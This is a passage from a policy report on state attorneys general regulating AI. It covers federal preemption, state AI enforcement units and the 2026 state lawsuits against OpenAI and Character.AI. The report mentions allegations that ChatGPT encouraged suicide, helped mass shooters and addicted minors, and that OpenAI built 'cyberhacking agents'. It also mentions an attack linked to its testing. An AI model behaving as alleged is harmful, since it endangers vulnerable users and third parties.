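A case in Minnesota could affect California's law on sexual deepfakes. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued there in July over a ban on tools that "nudify" photos of real people, and that the US Justice Department backed the company. A judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and the company appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). A month later, *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported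 that xAI had blocked the law. If so, the relief presumably came from the appeals court. The report is not fully reliable, because it says xAI blocked the ban before it took effect, when the ban had been in force since 1 August.

### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. Paul Hastings' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* predicted that the task force would rely mainly on this rule, because companies develop and sell the most capable models across state and national borders.

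In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. It upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The ruling makes it harder to challenge California's AI laws because of their effects in other states. Like the pork ban, those laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike, and many of the companies they affect are based in California.

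The argument has some chance of succeeding. Several justices in the pork case were willing to weigh a law's burden on other states against its local benefits, and a pork producer can separate the pigs it sends to California more easily than a developer can train a separate model for the state. But no court is known to have struck down a California AI law on this ground. xAI did not raise the argument against AB 2013, and the US Justice Department argued equal protection instead when it joined the Colorado case.

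### What would survive

The attorney general would keep most of his tools if Congress preempted only laws about developing AI models, as the June draft proposed. The table is an estimate because courts would have to decide what "targeting the development of AI models" means.

| Tool | Likely effect of a law like the June draft |
|---|---|
| SB 53, on the most capable models | Suspended |
| AB 2013, on training data | Probably suspended |
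| SB 942, on labeling AI-generated media | Uncertain, because companies must build the labels into their systems |
| SB 243 and SB 1119, on companion chatbots | Mostly survive, though SB 1119's risk assessments before release may not |
| AB 621, on sexual deepfakes | Survives |
| Unfair Competition Law (UCL), for deception | Survives |
| UCL, for violations of SB 53 or AB 2013 | Suspended along with those laws |
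| Public nuisance | Probably survives |
| Supervision of charities, including OpenAI's foundation | Survives |

Bans on deception are the safest from preemption because they apply to every business. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers used a state consumer law to sue over claims that "light" cigarettes were less harmful. A federal statute preempted state rules on cigarette advertising that were based on smoking and health, but the Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue because the duty not to deceive was general. Bonta could make the same argument for his claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions.

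The rest of the OpenAI lawsuit would be more exposed to preemption. The UCL and nuisance law don't target AI, but Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. The company could argue that such an order would in effect regulate model development. Federal safety standards would strengthen that argument. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety equipment. It did so even though the statute expressly preserved ordinary lawsuits.

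California's attorney general could also lose the power to subpoena AI companies on his own authority if Congress copied the law on national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New York's attorney general could sue national banks for breaking state lending laws but could not issue subpoenas to them on his own authority. An attorney general without that power must sue before he can demand documents, often without knowing whether he has a case.

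Losing SB 53 would also make the UCL harder for the attorney general to use. Companies publish safety frameworks partly because SB 53 requires them to, and if they published less, the attorney general would have fewer statements to compare with their conduct. The maximum penalty per violation would be far smaller. A three-year suspension would also remove the main reason for funding most of the AI positions that Governor Newsom proposed in January 2026.

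## How does California compare with other states that police AI?

Texas gave its attorney general specialists who deal with AI before California did, setting up a privacy and technology team in June 2024, about 20 months before Rob Bonta named his program. New York announced an AI unit in November 2026 and, unlike California, said who runs it and which law it will enforce. At least nine states sued OpenAI before Bonta did. California's main advantages are that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there, and that it passed the country's first law on the most capable AI models.

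### Was the program the first of its kind?

The description of Bonta's program as the first of its kind has no clear source. Reuters did not use the phrase in its February story, and Bonta is not known to have used it. A law firm used it for New York's unit in the title of a client alert dated 25 November 2026, which is listed beside Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force*.

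Duball's *How Texas strives to be US state privacy enforcement leader* reported that California was then the only state to have enforced a comprehensive privacy law. The Texas Attorney General's Office later said, in July 2025, that it had been the first to sue under such a law. Both can be right only if Texas leaves out cases that a state settles as it files them, as California did in its 2022 case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

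Whether Bonta's program was the first of its kind depends on which teams count. No attorney general is known to have had a team only for AI before February 2026, and there is no public evidence that California had one either. If teams that handle both AI and privacy count, Texas had one before California.

### Texas, New Jersey and Connecticut

Texas attorney general Ken Paxton launched a team within his Consumer Protection Division on 4 June 2024. The Texas Tribune (2024) quoted him naming companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" among the team's concerns. *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus* (George and Newman, 2025) reports that the team had more than ten lawyers by March 2025. That is more specialist staff than Bonta has announced, though far fewer than the 28 positions his department wanted for SB 69, the failed bill on AI expertise.

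The Texas team mostly enforces privacy laws, but it soon took on AI cases too. In autumn 2024 the state settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software used generative AI to summarize hospital patients' charts. Paxton's office suggested that the company had misled customers about how often the software produced fabricated information. Pieces denied liability but agreed to make clearer disclosures in its advertising. Paxton then opened investigations of Character.AI in December 2024 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in February 2025.

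The Texas office says it investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies in the team's first year. It also lists a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over facial recognition among that year's results. The team probably deserves little credit for that settlement, because Texas sued in February 2022 and settled less than two months after the team started.

New Jersey concentrated on discrimination. In January 2025 the New Jersey Attorney General's Office announced a Civil Rights and Technology Initiative, based on the state's existing Law Against Discrimination. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) explains how that law applies when employers, landlords and other businesses use automated tools to make decisions about people. The division's *Civil Rights and Technology* says the job of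 the initiative's "Innovation Lab" is to build tools for the division's own staff, for example to improve how they handle complaints. The initiative is not known to have led to a lawsuit over AI.

Connecticut Attorney General William Tong, who gave the February interview with Bonta, is not known to have an AI team, but his office has had a privacy department since 2015. California has had a privacy unit since 2012, when Kamala Harris was attorney general, so Bonta already had a unit to build on.

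### New York's two offices

New York is the closest comparison. Its attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) on 17 November 2026, the day after Bonta sued OpenAI. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit's head is Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. James wrote in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026) that the unit belongs to that division and will lend its expertise to the rest of the office. Bonta has published none of these details about his program. James is not known to have given a budget or headcount for the unit.

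From 1 January 2027, the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to California's SB 53. It will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

The RAISE Act created a second office, DIGIT, to deal with developers day to day. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, so it does not answer to James. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that large developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January. According to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026), they must also file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents and requires no registration.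 New York's penalties are also higher for repeat offenders, at up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

Although a statute established DIGIT, the office didn't get its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, until September 2026, a little over three months before enforcement was due to begin.

### Utah and the joint task force

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in 2024 within the state's commerce department, has a different role from California's program. It studies AI, recommends legislation and can agree to reduce a company's exposure to penalties while the company tests a product under set conditions. Utah's consumer protection division and attorney general handle enforcement.

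Utah's attorney general, Derek Brown, also chairs a national AI task force with North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson. They launched it through the Attorney General Alliance in November 2025, and it first met on 14 January 2026, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). The task force aims to learn about AI risks from experts, develop "basic safeguards" for the industry and provide a standing forum, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*.

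OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in the task force. This gives small offices access to technical knowledge they could not otherwise afford, but they may have to investigate the companies providing it. When the task force began, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said he was grateful to be working with the attorneys general, according to the Utah Attorney General's Office, but several of them sued OpenAI within a year.

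| Office or team | Start | Legal basis and powers | Known staff | First AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas privacy and technology team | June 2024 | Privacy and consumer protection laws; can demand documents and sue | More than ten lawyers by March 2025 | Pieces Technologies settlement, 2024 |
| Utah Office of AI Policy | 2024 | State AI statute; advises and makes testing agreements | Unclear | Testing agreements with companies |
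| New Jersey Civil Rights and Technology Initiative | January 2025 | Law Against Discrimination; the division can investigate complaints | Unclear | Guidance on algorithms, 2025 |
| Attorney General Alliance task force | November 2025 | No enforcement power of its own | Two co-chairs | First meeting, January 2026 |
| California program | Named February 2026 | No statute of its own; the attorney general can investigate and sue | None announced | No case attributed to it |
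| New York DIGIT | First full-time hire September 2026 | RAISE Act; registers developers and receives reports | A deputy director | Developer registration, late 2026 |
| New York ASSET | November 2026 | RAISE Act and other state laws; investigates and enforces | Head named | RAISE Act enforcement, from January 2027 |

### The states that sued first

Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot when it sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. He called it the "first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit" against them, and that description appears to be correct.

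Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California, often described as the country's leading AI regulator, was therefore at least the tenth state to sue the company, and most of the states that sued earlier have Republican attorneys general.

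California may also be investigating harm to ChatGPT's users. PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about users' safety. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* says New York and California lead the investigation, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI* says 42 states are involved and names only New York as the leader. If ConsumerAffairs is right, Bonta could bring a second case against OpenAI, more like those other states have filed.

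### Defective product or dangerous testing?

Florida's lawsuit is about a consumer product, ChatGPT. In his office's *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made minors addicted to it. He also says OpenAI advertised it as reliable enough to help run a 2,000-acre farm or manage users' health care, without disclosing in those advertisements that it makes mistakes.

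Florida's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, public nuisance, strict liability and, against OpenAI alone, fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Florida would not have to prove what OpenAI knew, but it must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, not a service or a form of speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design. That ruling helps Uthmeier, though it does not bind the state court hearing his case.

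The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection laws. Their model is New Mexico's case against Meta. The jury in that case imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later added $567 million in other relief. Such a case depends more on whether the company told the truth about its product than on whether the product was defective. The same is true of Bonta's deception claim against OpenAI, but a California judge will decide it without a jury.

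| | Florida | The eight states | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | 1 June | 14 October | 16 November |
| Main danger alleged | ChatGPT's design and answers | ChatGPT's design and answers | Unsafe development and testing of models |
| Who is at risk | Users and people they may harm | Users, especially teenagers | The public, including people who never used ChatGPT |
| Main legal theories | Deception, product liability, negligence, nuisance | Deception and other consumer protection claims | Unfair competition, including deception, and nuisance |
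| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Altman | OpenAI | Two OpenAI entities |

The difference matters most for OpenAI's defenses. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* expects the company to argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that the people who were harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards. The first two arguments would do little against California, because breaking into a company's servers is not speech and no user was involved. OpenAI is already making the third argument. But Florida can point to deaths, while the known damage from the Hugging Face attack was modest.

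Florida also took a bigger risk by suing Altman personally. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features to release, and it will need evidence of his own decisions to hold him liable.

The two approaches overlap a little. The October suits also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of them ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the company can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand reaches further into OpenAI's research than most consumer protection cases would, and a judge may well find it too vague to order.

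### Why location matters

A state's courts can hear almost any claim against a company headquartered there, but courts in other states can hear only claims connected to what the company did in those states. According to George and Newman, a Texas appeals court dismissed one of the state's privacy suits against Google in January 2025 for lack of jurisdiction over the company. Despite the ruling, Google later paid $1.375 billion to settle several Texas cases.

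Florida spends several paragraphs of its complaint arguing that each defendant has enough ties to the state to be sued there. That should be fairly easy to show for the OpenAI companies, since ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. It would be much harder in a case about an unreleased model that nobody in Florida had used. California, where OpenAI is based, is therefore the natural place for a state lawsuit over what happens inside the company's labs. Its attorney general can also compel local employees to testify without asking another state's courts for help.

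Bonta's supervision of charities gave him influence over OpenAI's restructuring that only Delaware's attorney general shared. He also enforces SB 53, which Cease and colleagues describe as the first law of its kind in the country. That advantage will shrink in January, when the RAISE Act gives New York similar powers over mostly the same companies.

California's reach also depends on companies staying in the state. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas. Bonta can still sue it over harm to Californians, but he may have more trouble policing decisions made outside the state.

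### Are attorneys general good AI regulators?

The legal scholar Danielle Citron made the best-known academic case for attorneys general as technology regulators in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016). Citron found that they had often acted on privacy before federal agencies did, helped by broad legal powers, specialized staff and cooperation between states. Much of this applies to AI. Paul Singer, a former Texas enforcement official, told Duball that privacy units in different states "have regular calls with one another", so one office's expertise can help the others.

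Law firms that advise companies, such as Benesch, also tend to think that existing laws give attorneys general ample authority. Buchalter's *The AG Line* (2026) tells companies to expect ordinary cases about discrimination, privacy or deception, in which the use of AI is not itself the offense. This view is convincing for a product like Pieces Technologies' software, where the state could compare an advertisement with the facts, but less convincing for dangerous testing, where the law has no settled standard of care.

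Margaret Lemos, another legal scholar, is more skeptical of lawsuits that attorneys general bring on the public's behalf. In *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012), she argued that they can raise the same conflicts of interest as private class actions, with fewer safeguards for the people represented. An attorney general may prefer a quick settlement and good publicity to the remedy that victims need. Few people vote based on the terms of a settlement, which weakens the usual reply that voters can remove an attorney general.

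AI companies object mainly to having many regulators. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have all called for national standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). The attorneys general who opposed preemption in 2025 answered that blocking state laws before Congress set any standards would risk "disastrous consequences for our communities".

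Many state attorneys general also want federal AI rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). So the disagreement is more about whether states should have to stop policing AI in the meantime than about whether national rules are desirable.

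States can avoid conflicting rules. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If California and New York joined the platform, a developer's report to one state could alert the other.

#### Cost

Skilled staff are expensive, and other parts of government want them too. StateScoop cites a November survey of state technology officials in which 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. The survey covered how states govern their own use of AI, but attorneys general recruit from the same pool of specialists. In Texas, a lawyer at Orrick told Duball that "an influx of new funding" had let Paxton hire experienced lawyers for his team.

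A successful case can bring in far more than a team costs, but only if the defendant can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months after Kentucky sued, so Kentucky may struggle to collect any penalty it wins.

#### One company at a time

A lawsuit binds only the company that the state sued. OpenAI raised this objection to the October cases, calling for policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A settlement can still influence competitors. After Meta agreed in August 2026 to new child safety measures and a settlement worth up to $18 billion, it quickly urged other companies to adopt similar measures (Levy, 2026). A company that has accepted costly restrictions has good reason to want its rivals to face them too.

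#### Delay

Large companies can afford to fight lawsuits for years. Meta resisted Texas's facial recognition suit for more than two years before settling, and the cases attorneys general filed against it in 2023 over harm to children lasted into 2026. Courts can also hold up new laws. In August 2024, a federal court blocked part of a Texas law protecting children online before it took effect, and it blocked more of the law in February 2025.

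Such delays are a bigger problem with AI than with most products. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI released one new model in March 2026 and another in April. If the cases against OpenAI take as long as the ones against Meta, courts will be ruling in 2029 on models the company has long since replaced. An early injunction would help, but the state would have to persuade a judge before seeing most of the company's internal records.
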